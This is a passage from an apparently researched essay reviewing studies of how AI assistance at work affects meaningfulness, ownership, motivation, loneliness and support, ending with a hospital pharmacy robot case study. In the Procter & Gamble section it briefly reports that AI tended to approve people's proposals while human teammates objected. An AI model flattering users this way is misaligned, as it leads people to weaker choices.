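Students in the Human Confirmation group could accept or reject what the AI wrote but were instructed not to offer ideas. They were less satisfied than the other two groups and found the process less flexible and less effective. In essays about the experience, they expressed less pride in their stories and a weaker sense of partnership with the AI. One felt "super removed from the content of the story". The Human Creativity group did not differ clearly from the Copilot group in pride or sense of partnership, although it had left the drafting to the AI.

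This result supports the idea that directing a machine can be an achievement. Danaher and Nyholm argued that people who direct a machine keep more of the credit than those who follow or maintain it, and the students who supplied the idea and the outline seem to have felt that they had kept more of the credit. The three groups took about equally long, so time spent on the story does not explain why the Human Confirmation group was less satisfied.

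However, the Human Confirmation group also produced weaker stories. Raters, who included fellow students, scored the stories on a seven-point scale, and the change in overall quality from the first day to the second was 0.43 points better for the Copilot group. Students complained that the AI's writing was "generic" and "flat", and they may have been less proud partly because their stories were worse. The evidence on how the process felt is also weaker when measured as a change. The Human Confirmation group's rating for flexibility fell from 5.10 to 4.31 between the two days, but it was not statistically clear that this fall differed from the other groups' changes.

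The quality of the output may also explain an apparent conflict with the results of Lee and colleagues. The professionals who copied AI text were more satisfied with the result than those who wrote alone, whereas the students who only approved AI text were the least satisfied group. A competent work email is a success even if it is generic, but a generic story is usually a disappointment, especially to someone who has just spent up to 105 minutes on it and had to keep their own ideas out.

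How much direction a person gives the AI probably matters too. Zwingmann's keyword group gave it some direction, but a title and a few keywords leave nearly every decision open. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), a study of AI-written goals, cites research by Joshi and Vogel (2025) in which people who wrote longer prompts for a piece of fiction kept a stronger sense of ownership. Longer prompts take more work, but they also specify more of the story.

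Even modest AI help can weaken people's sense that their writing is their own. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), people who wrote with generic AI suggestions rated their ownership of the text 1.03 points lower than people who wrote without them, and coaching from an AI with an assigned persona lowered ownership by 0.85 points. Personalising the assistance recovered 0.43 points, about half of the loss from persona coaching. These results suggest that collaboration can do harm even when the person stays involved, and that people's sense of ownership depends partly on whether the text sounds like them, not only on how much of it they wrote.

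### Returning to work without AI

The professionals in the study by Lee and colleagues did a second writing task, and this time none of them used AI. Comparing the two tasks shows why enjoyment can be a misleading guide to meaningfulness.

After the first task, people who had copied AI text reported more enjoyment and more satisfaction with the result than those who had written alone, with gains of up to 29%. People can enjoy a task and still find it less meaningful. A personnel officer who pastes in a well-phrased letter may be glad to save the effort and satisfied with the letter, but find the work less meaningful because they doubt they were needed.

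The advantage disappeared as soon as people had to work without AI. After the second task, those who had copied from the AI were 21% less satisfied with their results than those who had written alone both times, and their confidence and sense of meaningfulness remained lower. Those who had collaborated with AI did not have the same drop in satisfaction.

Both groups had just written a text by hand, so the difference must come from what they did before it. One explanation is that after seeing a polished text appear in seconds, people may find their own writing slow and clumsy by comparison. Yin told Penn State that the initial enjoyment came from getting a good result with little effort, which left people reluctant to do the work themselves. They had also seen that AI might be able to replace them. Another possibility is that the copying group tried less hard the second time and wrote worse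 texts. Independent ratings of the second texts would help distinguish these explanations. If outside raters found the copying group's texts as good as the other group's, people's standards had probably changed rather than the quality of their work.

The entire experiment took 20 to 30 minutes, so the lasting losses were tracked only until the end of one more task. Penn State's release nevertheless presents them as a sign that going back to manual work does not easily undo the damage. A follow-up survey of 270 people found similar patterns in real work beyond writing, which makes the result more believable outside the experiment. However, people who already found their work pointless may have been more inclined to copy.

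An earlier set of experiments, also published in *Scientific Reports*, found a similar drop in motivation. *Research: Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the researchers' article in Harvard Business Review, describes four studies with more than 3,500 participants. People did tasks such as writing Facebook posts, performance reviews and emails, with or without generative AI, and then moved on to a different task. According to the reprint by the American Association for Physician Leadership, those who used AI on the first task and worked alone on the next reported an average fall of 11% in intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake, and a 20% rise in boredom. Both measures stayed about the same for people who worked without AI throughout.

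AI also improved the first task, making performance reviews longer and more analytical and emails warmer. An employer who looked only at the output would see a benefit, and might blame an employee's boredom on the dull second task.

People felt less in control while they worked with AI. When they then worked alone, their sense of control recovered but their motivation fell. This is hard to reconcile with the simple view that people find work rewarding whenever they have control over it. It is compatible with self-determination theory, because autonomy is only one of the three needs the theory describes. Someone who has regained control may still feel less competent, as the people who copied AI text did in Lee's experiment.

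Liu and colleagues suggest that AI takes away the most mentally demanding part of a task, which is often what makes it interesting. They recommend that people start the day with demanding work of their own and leave AI-assisted tasks until later, so that they avoid a sharp change from easy to hard work on the same day. But they would still face that change the next morning, and half-hour experiments cannot show whether a night's rest is enough to reset their expectations.

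Liu's participants also collaborated with AI but lost motivation, while Lee's collaborators were largely protected. The two teams set up collaboration differently. Lee's collaborators had to write a draft before using the system, whereas AI could produce much of the content in Liu's studies, so some of that collaboration was probably closer to copying. The teams also measured different things, and someone can be bored by a task and still think it worth doing.

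News coverage has sometimes overstated the results. According to the headline of the Fortune article *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025), AI makes employees "bored with their jobs", but the experiments measured boredom with the next task.

### Is it the mental effort?

In a study of 225 university students, *Generative AI boosts performance but diminishes experience in creative writing*, those who used ChatGPT for a creative writing task produced more creative work with less difficulty and effort than those who wrote without it, particularly if English was not their first language. But they valued the experience less. This is consistent with the idea that AI removes meaning by removing thought, which predicts that people will value a task less whenever it becomes easier.

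Psychologists have a related idea called the IKEA effect. People tend to value an object more if they helped make it, even if they only assembled a shelf. Hosanagar and Ahn think their least satisfied students show something like it. Struggling with a paragraph gives people a reason to care about it that they wouldn't have if they had just accepted it from an AI.

Effort alone is not a convincing explanation, though, because people don't value everything they work hard on. In most of these experiments, the people who made less effort also made fewer decisions, used fewer skills and contributed less to the result, and any of these could have lowered their ratings. The best evidence that effort isn't the whole explanation comes from the students who wrote their own outlines and left the drafting to ChatGPT. They did much less of the work but were still about as proud as those who worked on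 every stage.

To test directly whether effort or influence over the result matters more to meaningfulness, an experiment could have one group spend an hour correcting the formatting of an AI-written campaign plan and another spend five minutes choosing which of six AI-written plans the client should use. The first group should find its task more meaningful if effort matters more, and the second group should if influence does.

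There is some survey evidence that how people use AI matters. Allwork.Space's *AI Reliance Undermines Confidence At Work, New Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,923 volunteers in Canada and the United States, six in ten of whom said that AI "did most of the thinking". People who relied on it passively reported less confidence in their reasoning and less ownership of their ideas, while those who challenged its answers kept their confidence. But people who are already confident may be more likely to challenge AI, so the survey doesn't show that challenging it would help others.

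Ownership can affect what people do later, as well as how they feel. In *Optimized but Unowned*, people felt less ownership of goals that AI had written and did less to pursue them. The difference in ownership statistically accounted for 32% of the difference in action, so most of that difference had other causes. Even the 32% assumes that nothing else raised both ownership and action. Still, the result fits the slogan experiment. When AI does the creative part, people may contribute less afterwards. A manager who has AI write the team's yearly goals could end up with better-worded goals that fewer people pursue.

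### From a half-hour task to a job

In an early experiment described by Nikolova and colleagues, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave some of 444 professionals access to ChatGPT for realistic writing tasks. Those with access worked faster, wrote better texts and reported higher job satisfaction and more confidence in their abilities. Two weeks later, the gain in satisfaction had disappeared. The novelty may have worn off, or the effect of one session may not last through two weeks of ordinary work. The losses found in later experiments could also be temporary, but most of those experiments had no such follow-up.

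American users of generative AI spend about five hours of a 40-hour week with it. If it made those five hours 10% less meaningful, as copying did in Lee's experiment, and left the other 35 unchanged, the week as a whole would be roughly 1.25% less meaningful. If the loss carried over into all the hours without AI, the week would be 10% less meaningful. The drop when people return to working without AI may therefore matter more for the job than the loss during the AI task, and how long it lasts is the most important question these experiments leave open.

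The harm could shrink or grow as people repeat the tasks. They might get used to the contrast and stop comparing every email they write with a machine's, in which case the experiments exaggerate the harm. Or a small loss of confidence might lead them to rely on AI more, practise less and lose more confidence, and then the experiments miss most of the harm.

Workers also usually have some choice about when to use AI, which the participants lacked. A nurse might give AI the discharge forms and keep the conversations with families. None of these experiments tests that arrangement, since the researchers chose both the task and how participants did it. The experiments are better evidence about employers who require everyone to start from an AI draft. Even then, the loss of meaning would depend on which tasks the rule covered.

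Most participants wrote for nobody in particular and never saw what became of their text. At work, an email has a reader who may be grateful for it or annoyed by it, and a campaign has colleagues who will remember whose idea it was. Using AI to reply to a bereaved customer could take away much more meaning than using it to write a practice memo, and using it for a weekly sales summary might take away none. The experiments also lack colleagues, except for the design registered as *Human-AI interaction in the workplace*, in which people create a book cover with either another participant or ChatGPT and then answer questions about their motivation. Unlike the slogan experiment, it changes the actual partner and not only the name on the work, so it comes closer to testing whether people miss a human colleague.

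The AI systems in these studies were also simpler than the agents of late 2026. Hosanagar and Ahn used ChatGPT 3.5 and argue that the gap in satisfaction should persist with better models, because people will still want to make their own creative decisions. That seems plausible for pride in having had the idea, but less plausible for complaints about flat writing, which a better model could fix.

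An agent that researches, writes and checks a whole report could put its user in the same position as the Human Confirmation group, with nothing to do except approve the result. It could also let the user take on a project that was previously too big for them and make the most important decisions about it. The experiments provide some evidence about the first situation. To study the second, researchers would have to give people weeks with an agent and a project they cared about, and compare them with people who had the same time for a smaller project of their own.

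## Human contact: team experiments and studies of loneliness

AI coworkers could make jobs less meaningful by reducing human contact, for example when someone asks an AI system rather than a colleague to check a contract. For this to happen, people who work with AI must deal less with one another, or get less out of it when they do, and the lost contact must have made the job feel more worthwhile. The second condition is plausible, since relatedness was the need most closely associated with meaningfulness in Nikolova and Cnossen's European data. The first is harder to check because few studies count how often colleagues talk. Some experiments avoid this problem by giving participants an AI teammate in place of a human one.

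### A colleague, an AI system or both

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, who took part in one-day online workshops between May and July 2024. They worked on real problems from their own business units, such as developing new products or packaging, and the best proposals would go to the units' leaders. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, who talked by video call.

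Outside experts rated the proposals without knowing how the participants had worked. The participants also rated their emotions from 1 to 7 before and after the task. The positive score combined enthusiasm, energy and excitement, and the negative score combined anxiety, frustration and distress. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between each group and people who worked alone without AI.

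| | Quality of proposal | Change in positive emotions | Change in negative emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, no AI | +0.24 | +0.27 | +0.14 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | +0.46 | −0.23 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | +0.64 | −0.24 |

Two comparisons among these four groups matter for human contact. Giving a pair an AI tool raised their positive emotions by 0.37 compared with pairs without one, so the tool did not spoil the pleasure of working together. People whose only partner was AI felt no less enthusiastic, at least for a day, than people whose only partner was a colleague. Their positive emotions were 0.19 higher, but the reported margins of error are wide enough for that difference to be chance.

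Working alone with AI reduced negative emotions, but working with a colleague did not, perhaps partly because colleagues disagree. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that some friction is useful, and their data may contain an example. Each participant or pair produced five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. The researchers suggest that AI tends to approve people's proposals, while a human teammate is more likely to object.

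The researchers did not measure meaningfulness, and people can be excited by work without finding it meaningful. The difference matters because many participants relied heavily on AI, which wrote more than three quarters of the sentences in a substantial share of the proposals. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, professionals who copied AI text also enjoyed the task more, yet they found it less meaningful. Something similar could have happened at Procter & Gamble. People with AI may not have been especially proud of their proposals, since they were 9 percentage points less likely to expect them to rank in the top tenth, even though the proposals were better on average.

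The setting may also have favoured AI. Participants had joined a company programme to learn about generative AI, and those in the AI groups began with an hour of training on it. Those assigned to work without AI therefore had a reason to be disappointed. The researchers first measured emotions after assigning people to groups, which should account for any disappointment people already felt, but not for disappointment that developed during the day.

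Most of the pairs were also strangers to each other. Replacing someone you met that morning is a weak test of whether people miss human company, because you have no shared history with them to lose. Dell'Acqua and colleagues express the same reservation about long-term relationships.

The quality ratings may be a better guide than the emotion ratings to how much contact coworkers will have in the future. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it, which gives employers a reason to assign one person instead of two. But about 15% of the proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with about 6% of those from people working alone without it, so a company that mainly wants a few outstanding ideas has a reason to keep people working together.

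### Talking to an AI partner

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, recorded every message that people sent to a human or AI partner, which can show what people lose or gain in conversation in a way that emotion ratings do not. The study ran on Pairit, a platform first called MindMeld. In October 2024, people in the United States had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report. Of the 2,310 people who finished the task, the researchers kept 1,258 who worked with an AI agent and 976 who worked with another person, after excluding pairs in which one person had dropped out.

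The agent used GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. It could chat, rewrite the text, and choose or generate pictures, but only the human could submit an advertisement. In those respects it was closer to the agents of late 2026 than most systems in this field were, though it was much less capable than those agents.

People sent 56% more messages to an AI partner than to a human one. (United Nations University's summary, *When Your Teammate Is a Bot*, gives 137%, a figure from an earlier version of the paper.) A language model sorted the messages into types. Those about content or procedure counted as task talk, and those that built rapport or expressed feelings counted as interpersonal talk. With an AI partner, the share of task talk was 24% higher and the share of interpersonal talk 19% lower.

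A smaller share of a larger number can still be a larger number. The reported differences imply roughly the following averages:

| Per person | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 22 | 35 |
| Task messages | 8 | 16 |
| Interpersonal messages | 13 | 16 |

These estimates, made by multiplying average shares by average totals, suggest that people sent AI about as many friendly or emotional messages as they would have sent a person, or slightly more, along with many more instructions. Some of the "interpersonal" messages may have had little to do with friendship, since the category included attitudes to the task, and a remark such as "I love that headline" could qualify.

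The paper's examples show the difference in tone. One person apologised to a human partner for a delay caused by getting coffee, and the partner told them to take their time. People working with AI were more likely to ask for a picture of a professional at a desk. In human pairs, people with a higher share of interpersonal talk submitted more advertisements. With AI, more interpersonal talk was associated with worse advertisements. Although both results are correlations, they suggest that chatting helps people work with each other but not with AI.

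Ju and Aral did not tell participants until the end whether their partner was a human or an AI. About 95% of those with an AI partner guessed correctly, but only 57% of those with a human partner were confident that it was a person. The researchers counted undecided answers as guesses of AI. Suspicion may have made some people in the human pairs less chatty, in which case the experiment understates the difference between how people talk to a colleague they know is human and one they know is a machine.

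Message counts are no better than emotions as a measure of meaningfulness. Someone can exchange forty friendly messages about an advertisement they consider pointless, or work in near silence on something they care about. Even if the researchers had looked for a drop in meaningfulness and found one, they could not have attributed it to lost contact alone, because people with an AI partner also made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves. The experiments on writing suggest that giving up that part of the work can reduce people's sense of ownership.

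### Lonely after a day with AI

Most people spend weeks in a job where more of their questions go to an AI system, rather than choosing between a human and an AI partner for 40 minutes. In *No Person Is an Island*, Tang, Koopman and colleagues (2023) studied how this affects people, using surveys, a field experiment and a simulation. Their four studies covered 794 employees in Taiwan, Indonesia, the United States and Malaysia.

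They started from the theory that people constantly check, without noticing, whether others accept and value them. A colleague who answers a question also smiles, nods or looks bored. An AI system answers without any of these signals. According to the theory, the person then feels short of company and may either seek other people out, for example by helping a coworker, or feel lonely and withdraw, then sleep badly or drink more after work.

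The first study, in spring 2021, followed 166 engineers at a Taiwanese biomedical company. In the first week, they reported how often they interacted with AI. In the second week, they reported their loneliness and their wish for company. In the third week, a coworker rated how much each engineer helped others, and a relative living with them reported their sleep and drinking. Engineers who used AI more wanted more company, and those who wanted more company helped others more. Heavier AI users were also lonelier, and lonelier engineers slept worse and drank more.

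People with a stronger wish for company tended to help more, but loneliness had almost no relationship with helping. The overall correlation between AI use and helping was only 0.10, too weak to distinguish from chance in a group of this size.

Engineers who interacted with AI more often did not interact with coworkers any less often (the correlation was −0.03), which counts against the idea that AI reduces contact. How often they interacted with coworkers was also nearly unrelated to how lonely they were, while the quality of those interactions was weakly related to loneliness. If AI was making these engineers lonely, the reason was probably not that they talked to coworkers less. It may be, as Tang and colleagues propose, that dealing with AI is itself unsatisfying. However, these comparisons between engineers would not reveal a drop in contact that happened across the whole company before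 the study.

The second study was an experiment at an Indonesian property company, where consultants used AI to match customers with homes and to estimate prices. Tang and colleagues told some consultants to use AI as much as possible for three working days and others not to use it at all. Of the 126 participants, 120 completed the experiment. The AI group ended up 2.1 points lonelier, or one and a half times the standard deviation among the Taiwanese engineers on the same questions. It also wanted more company, and relatives again reported worse sleep among the lonelier consultants. The link between loneliness and drinking did not clearly reappear.

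An effect that large after three days calls for some caution. The two instructions were extremes, and neither resembles the gradual arrival of a new tool. Consultants who suddenly had to work without a system they normally relied on may have turned to colleagues for help, which would have made the other group look lonelier by comparison. Everyone also knew which instruction they had received. The effect was more than twice as large among people who tended to worry about being abandoned as among those who worried least.

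Both studies predate ChatGPT and used systems that estimated prices or helped to design equipment. A chat assistant that apologises, jokes and asks about the weekend at least imitates the signals that, according to the theory, people look for. This might either reduce loneliness or keep people talking to software for longer.

According to Medical Xpress (2023), Tang advised leaving team decisions and other social tasks to people and giving AI the tedious and repetitive ones. But dull tasks can be social too. An engineer who doesn't know how to fill in a form has a reason to walk over to a colleague's desk, and the conversation that follows may be about anything. If AI handles every form, the engineer still sees colleagues in team meetings but loses this reason to talk to them.

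### Does AI make people lonely, or do lonely people use AI?

Survey results may reflect *reverse causation*, in which the supposed effect is really the cause. An engineer who feels left out may put questions to an AI instead of to colleagues. AI use and loneliness would then rise together even if AI made nobody lonely. Measuring AI use a week before loneliness, as Tang and colleagues did in Taiwan, only partly addresses this problem, because someone who is lonely this week was probably lonely last week too.

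The three-day Indonesian experiment does deal with the problem, since the researchers chose at random who used AI. HealthDay's *Working With AI Might Make for Lonely Workers* (2023) reported that the findings show only an association, not that AI causes loneliness. That is too cautious about this experiment, but it is right about the later steps, such as the link between loneliness and bad sleep. Nobody was assigned to be lonely, so bad sleep could have caused the loneliness.

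A much larger survey shows how hard these questions are to settle without an experiment. In *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress*, Bather, Cuevas and colleagues (2026) analysed answers that the Census Bureau collected from 6,238 employed adults in the United States in March 2026. Respondents said whether they had used AI for each of 11 kinds of work task, such as searching for information, writing or analysing data. About 52% had used it for at least one.

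People who used AI for more kinds of task were more satisfied with their lives, but also more likely to say they felt lonely at least sometimes. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, using AI for about three more kinds of task (one standard deviation) went with life satisfaction 0.11 standard deviations higher and loneliness 13% more common. Compared with the survey average of about 26 lonely people in 100, 13% more would be 29 or 30. There was no clear relationship with anxiety and depression.

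The link with loneliness appeared only after adjustment. Here is how it changed as the researchers took more into account:

| Adjusted for | Difference in loneliness per standard deviation of AI tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +4% (could be chance) |
| Age, sex, ethnicity and marital status | +6% (could be chance) |
| Also education, income and region | +10% |
| Also occupation and working from home | +13% |

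This is because AI users tend to have other advantages. In this survey, 42% of them had household incomes of at least $150,000, compared with 17% of non-users, and they were more likely to be married. Well-off and married people are less often lonely, so a simple comparison of users and non-users partly hides any harm from AI.

The link grew slightly, from 10% to 13%, when the analysis adjusted for working from home. AI users work from home more and see less of their colleagues, but if that explained the link, the adjustment should have weakened it. Bather and colleagues take this as a sign that AI displaces informal contact in ways that working from home does not capture, though they acknowledge that they did not measure contact. The same step also adjusted for occupation, so no one can tell which of the two made the difference. The change is also small compared with the margin of error,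 which runs from 2% to 25%.

People who worked from home were not consistently lonelier, and those who did so three or four days a week were less often lonely than those who never did. In Kemp's Gallup survey, most of the frequent AI users reported no change in how much they collaborated with others. Together with the Taiwanese correlations, these findings make a large drop in contact look unlikely so far, at least one that workers themselves would notice.

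The American data may reflect reverse causation. Bather and colleagues give the example of lonely people who withdraw from working with others and turn to AI. Reverse causation could also affect the other result, because people who are happy with their lives may be more willing to try new tools. The questions were also broad. "How often do you feel lonely?" covers evenings and weekends as well as work, and someone may be lonely because of a divorce. A person who had tried AI once for each of six tasks counted as a heavier user than a programmer who spends all day with one coding agent.

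People can be more satisfied with their lives and also lonelier. Suppose a grant writer finishes at four instead of six because AI drafts the budget section that a colleague used to help with. She gains two hours with her children but has one fewer person to talk to at work, so she may be more satisfied with her life even though her working day is lonelier. The survey did not measure whether respondents found their jobs more or less worthwhile, and neither result would be surprising. Many people in lonely jobs, such as night-shift nurses or field biologists, consider their work important.

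### When all the answers come from one person

A second problem, *shared-method bias*, arises when researchers measure the supposed cause and effect in the same way, usually by asking one person about both. Someone in a bad mood may exaggerate every complaint, and someone agreeable may say yes to every statement. Either can make answers about unrelated things correlate.

Tang and colleagues reduced this risk by asking coworkers about helping and relatives about sleep, so a lonely engineer's mood could not directly influence those answers. But the engineers themselves reported both their AI use and their loneliness, so the link between those two, the most important in the study, was the least protected from this risk.

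In the American survey, each person answered all the questions in one sitting, which raises the risk of shared-method bias. Bad moods are an unlikely explanation for the results, because they would raise loneliness and lower life satisfaction, while people who used more AI reported more loneliness but higher satisfaction. A tendency to give high answers to every question could produce both results, but it should also have raised the scores for anxiety and depression, which hardly differed. These findings are slightly reassuring about shared-method bias, but they don't rule out reverse causation.

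The problem is more serious in *Effects of Employee–Artificial Intelligence (AI) Collaboration on Counterproductive Work Behaviors (CWBs)* (Meng, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a scenario experiment on whether AI might lead people to behave badly at work, for example by gossiping or coming in late. The 167 participants imagined a job in which AI was either powerful and used as needed, or of little use and hardly touched. The scenario also described a leader who either listened and encouraged people or cared only about results.

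People who imagined working with the useful AI expected to feel slightly lonelier (2.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.5). Those who expected to be lonelier also expected to be more emotionally tired, and those who expected more tiredness expected to behave worse. The researchers conclude that AI collaboration leads to bad behaviour through loneliness and fatigue.

Only the first step in that chain was tested by random assignment. For the other steps, the same people answered questions about loneliness, fatigue and misconduct in an imaginary job, one after another. The relationship between loneliness and fatigue was very strong, at 0.82, as one would expect if many participants were simply judging how bad the job sounded. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that real employees who work with AI gossip more.

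### What a supportive boss changes

Meng and colleagues also concluded that a supportive leader protects people from the loneliness that AI causes. Their averages show something different:

| Expected loneliness (1–7) | Works with useful AI | Hardly uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive leader | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Unsupportive leader | 3.71 | 3.75 |

AI made no difference to expected loneliness when the leader was unsupportive, but raised it by about two thirds of a point when the leader was supportive. If leader support protected workers from this effect, AI would have raised expected loneliness most where support was lowest. One possible explanation is that AI takes away good company, and workers whose boss never listens have less of it to lose.

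The leader's support still affected expected loneliness far more than the AI did. Employees who had a supportive leader and worked with an AI system expected to be much less lonely than those who had an unsupportive leader and little or no AI. It therefore still makes sense to advise managers to take an interest in their staff, but as a way to reduce loneliness in general, not as a specific remedy for loneliness caused by AI.

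The scenario also does not test what happens when AI replaces a person, because the comparison group had a system that couldn't solve their problems rather than a human colleague. Some participants may have rated the AI version as lonelier because they pictured fewer conversations, but the researchers never told them there would be fewer.

### Does help from AI feel like support?

Colleagues provide help as well as company. Their help can make someone feel that the organisation values their work and cares how they are, which psychologists call *perceived organisational support*. This feeling overlaps with relatedness.

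In *Man or machine*, Ossadnik and colleagues (2023) asked 225 students to imagine a side job in which they received identical help from a coworker, an AI voice assistant or an ordinary computer. The students felt less supported by the organisation when the help came from the voice assistant or the computer than when it came from a person. They felt similarly supported with either machine, so the assistant's ability to talk did little to make them feel that somebody cared.

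This fits Bieber and Unruh's account of solidarity, in which help is valuable partly because the helper gives something up. There may also be a more ordinary explanation, which is that help from a coworker, unlike help from a voice assistant, shows that the company has hired enough people, or at least that it lets them spend time on one another.

But human help had drawbacks too. Students who imagined help from the coworker or the voice assistant reported less autonomy and higher psychological costs than those who imagined the ordinary computer. The voice assistant did worst in this comparison because it seemed as intrusive as a person and no more supportive than a computer. Autonomy and perceived support were related to job satisfaction, so replacing a coworker with a conventional program could improve a job by increasing autonomy but harm it by reducing support.

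The students only imagined the job, and the researchers measured satisfaction instead of meaningfulness. A voice assistant from 2023 or earlier also had limited abilities. Employees might feel differently about a present-day agent that spends an hour sorting out their expenses, particularly if their manager set it up because they had complained about doing expenses.

Here, too, much depends on what fills the time AI saves. A senior nurse who no longer has to explain the rota software could spend that time with a new nurse who has had a bad shift. Tang and colleagues observed a wish for company, which suggests that some people would use the time this way if they could. But the nurse can't do so if the employer fills the time with more patients or cuts a nursing job on the ward.

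## Case studies and interviews in workplaces

At two British hospitals, pharmacists got more time for patients after a machine took over some of their work, but less-qualified pharmacy assistants in the same rooms spent part of each day waiting for the machine. Case studies can show such differences because researchers see who gains from the time a machine saves and who gets the new chores. They are much less useful for judging the size of an effect, because most cover one or two workplaces without a comparison group, and workers often have to remember what the job was like before.

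### One robot, three jobs

*Reconfiguring Boundary Relations* (Barrett et al., 2011) draws on 20 days of observation and 41 interviews at two pharmacies whose hospitals had bought robots to store and dispense medicines. The first robot arrived in spring 2004 and the second in October 2005. Each was a closed store for about 10,000 items, in which a mechanical arm shelved boxes by barcode and retrieved them on request. The robots followed programmed rules, so they had little in common with chat assistants or AI agents.

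Three groups worked in each pharmacy. Pharmacists had university degrees and were the only people allowed to screen prescriptions. Technicians had at least two years of college training and did most of the labelling and picking. Assistants needed no prior training and stocked the shelves and supplied the wards. All three used the same shelves, and walking round them to fill a prescription was so routine that staff called it "shopping".

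The robot freed the pharmacists from dispensing and gave them more time for research and for patients on the wards, as they had hoped. The technicians valued their new work with the robot. They took courses on maintaining it, climbed ladders to free its arm when it jammed, and took over much of the routine reprogramming. One said that the pharmacy used to feel like a supermarket and that the robot was "like a step up". The chief technician came to know the machine so well that, according to a pharmacist, the others would be stuck if she left.

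The assistants had to load the robot, at first one box at a time. Not all the stock fitted, so they kept the rest on shelves and had to remember what was where. Boxes piled up on trolleys and on the floor at the back of the room. Assistants sometimes missed breaks or worked late to keep up. One warned a researcher who might ask about the robot, "I might bite your head off!"

| | Pharmacists | Technicians | Assistants |
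|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Less dispensing, more research and time with patients | Less picking, more repairs and programming | Loading the robot as well as stocking shelves |
| Control | Helped to plan the robot and set its rules | Could fix it, change its rules and jump its queue | Waited for the robot, and for technicians to fix it |
| Human contact | More with patients | Closer cooperation with pharmacists | More with technicians, mostly to ask for help or be supervised |
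| Recognition | Stronger standing in the hospital | Became the experts on the machine | Felt that their status had fallen |

Barrett et al. studied skills, status and visibility but did not ask anyone to rate how meaningful their work was. Both main theories of meaningful work would still predict a gain for the technicians, who were using more skills and had more say. Self-determination theory would also predict a loss for the assistants, because many had chosen the job for the freedom to work on their own and then lost it.

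The assistants had needed little supervision before the robot came. Afterwards, they saw more of the technicians than they wanted to, and talking to them reminded the assistants several times a day that other people were in charge. This was different from the extra conversation that someone lonely at work may need, but researchers who counted only how often colleagues spoke would have recorded an improvement.

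### Who could change the machine

Some of the assistants' problems came from the robot's mechanics, but many came from other people's decisions about it. Pharmacists and technicians had visited the manufacturer together and met for months to plan the installation without including the assistants.

Because the arm could move only one item at a time, the software put patients' prescriptions first, then orders for the wards, then loading. This order made sense for patients waiting for medicine. But at noon, when the clinics sent their patients down, an assistant standing beside a full trolley could see that her own work came last.

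Later changes followed the same pattern. A large ward order, such as 40 tubes of eye ointment, could occupy the robot's arm for several minutes while technicians at the front waited, so a pharmacist and the chief technician changed the software to reject orders for more than nine of any item. The change took effect by the next day, and assistants had to pick the larger orders from the shelves by hand.

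The assistants waited much longer for help with their own problems. In January 2005, the first pharmacy got a longer feed belt that let them load up to 60 products at once. Their separate link to the robot for ward orders came in February 2006, nearly two years after the robot arrived. A manager admitted that the senior staff had been "happy to let it ride" because the delay did not affect the front of the pharmacy.

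The least necessary loss came from password-restricted access to the cabinet. An assistant at the back of the robot could see when the arm got stuck, but she couldn't open the cabinet, so she had to walk to the front and fetch a technician. A researcher once watched a technician nudge a box back into place within seconds. The assistant had already asked for help five times that day. Another assistant said the restriction made her feel like "a second-class citizen".

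The robot also began to deliver some wrong medicines. Pharmacists and technicians assumed that the machine could not be at fault, so they watched the assistants load it. They came to see that loading it was harder than it looked, but they had not found the cause of the errors when the researchers left.

Barrett et al. conclude that the outcome could have been quite different if the assistants had received training and access to the robot. This is plausible, but the study can't test it because both pharmacies made much the same choices. The pharmacies also weren't independent cases, since they shared a chief pharmacist and passed solutions to each other.

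EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, compared AI-based systems for managing workers at two companies in the car industry, and the comparison supports the idea that workers' involvement matters. At the Belgian company, heavy reliance on automated coordination and monitoring undermined workers' autonomy and added to the risk of physical and mental strain. The Italian company combined its system with strong worker participation, and EU-OSHA presents it as the better example. Two companies in two countries differ in many other ways, though, so participation may be only part of the explanation.

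A manager at the pharmacy said that the assistants "had a lot of pain before they got their gain", whereas the other staff had both at nearly the same time. A survey in the first autumn might therefore have found that the robot had ruined the assistants' jobs, and one done two years later might have found a milder effect.

### When only the difficult calls are left

The pharmacists were glad to lose their routine work, but routine work can also give people a rest. Waardenburg (2024), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, uses qualitative research to question the optimistic view that AI simply enhances people's work. In one of her cases, as Ghosh and colleagues summarise it, AI took over the straightforward customer service queries, so employees spent more of their time on emotional support. They found this work more meaningful but were less satisfied, because the easy queries had given them a chance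 to catch their breath and the remaining ones had a "psychological heaviness".

This only partly supports the prediction that losing easy tasks would make people value each remaining task more but find the whole job less worthwhile. The employees came to find their work more meaningful but less satisfying, and in that respect their job had become more like teaching or nursing. An employer who measured only meaningfulness would have considered the change a success and missed the strain.

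Customer Experience Dive, a trade publication, describes a similar shift across the industry. Jonathan Schmidt, an analyst at the research company Gartner, told the publication that routine issues were disappearing from agents' work, which now called for more judgement. The article also warns of burnout. It relies on an analyst's impression and doesn't measure how agents feel, but it describes the same mechanism as Waardenburg's case.

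Employers could give people back some of the rest that easy calls provided. In a hypothetical example, an agent handles 25 simple five-minute calls and 15 difficult 15-minute calls a day. A chatbot that takes all the simple calls frees about two hours. With the same chatbot, the employer could fill that time with eight more difficult calls, raising the day's total of difficult calls from 15 to 23, or add only four and leave the agent about an hour for breaks, training or talking to colleagues.

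AI can also help workers during a call instead of handling the call itself. *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025) is based on a field visit and interviews with 13 workers at the call centre of a Chinese power grid company. The assistant reduced how much they had to type and memorise, but they also had to learn how to use it and comply with new requirements, and they described a psychological burden. Workers who no longer have to remember a tariff may have more attention for the caller, unless using the system takes up that attention.

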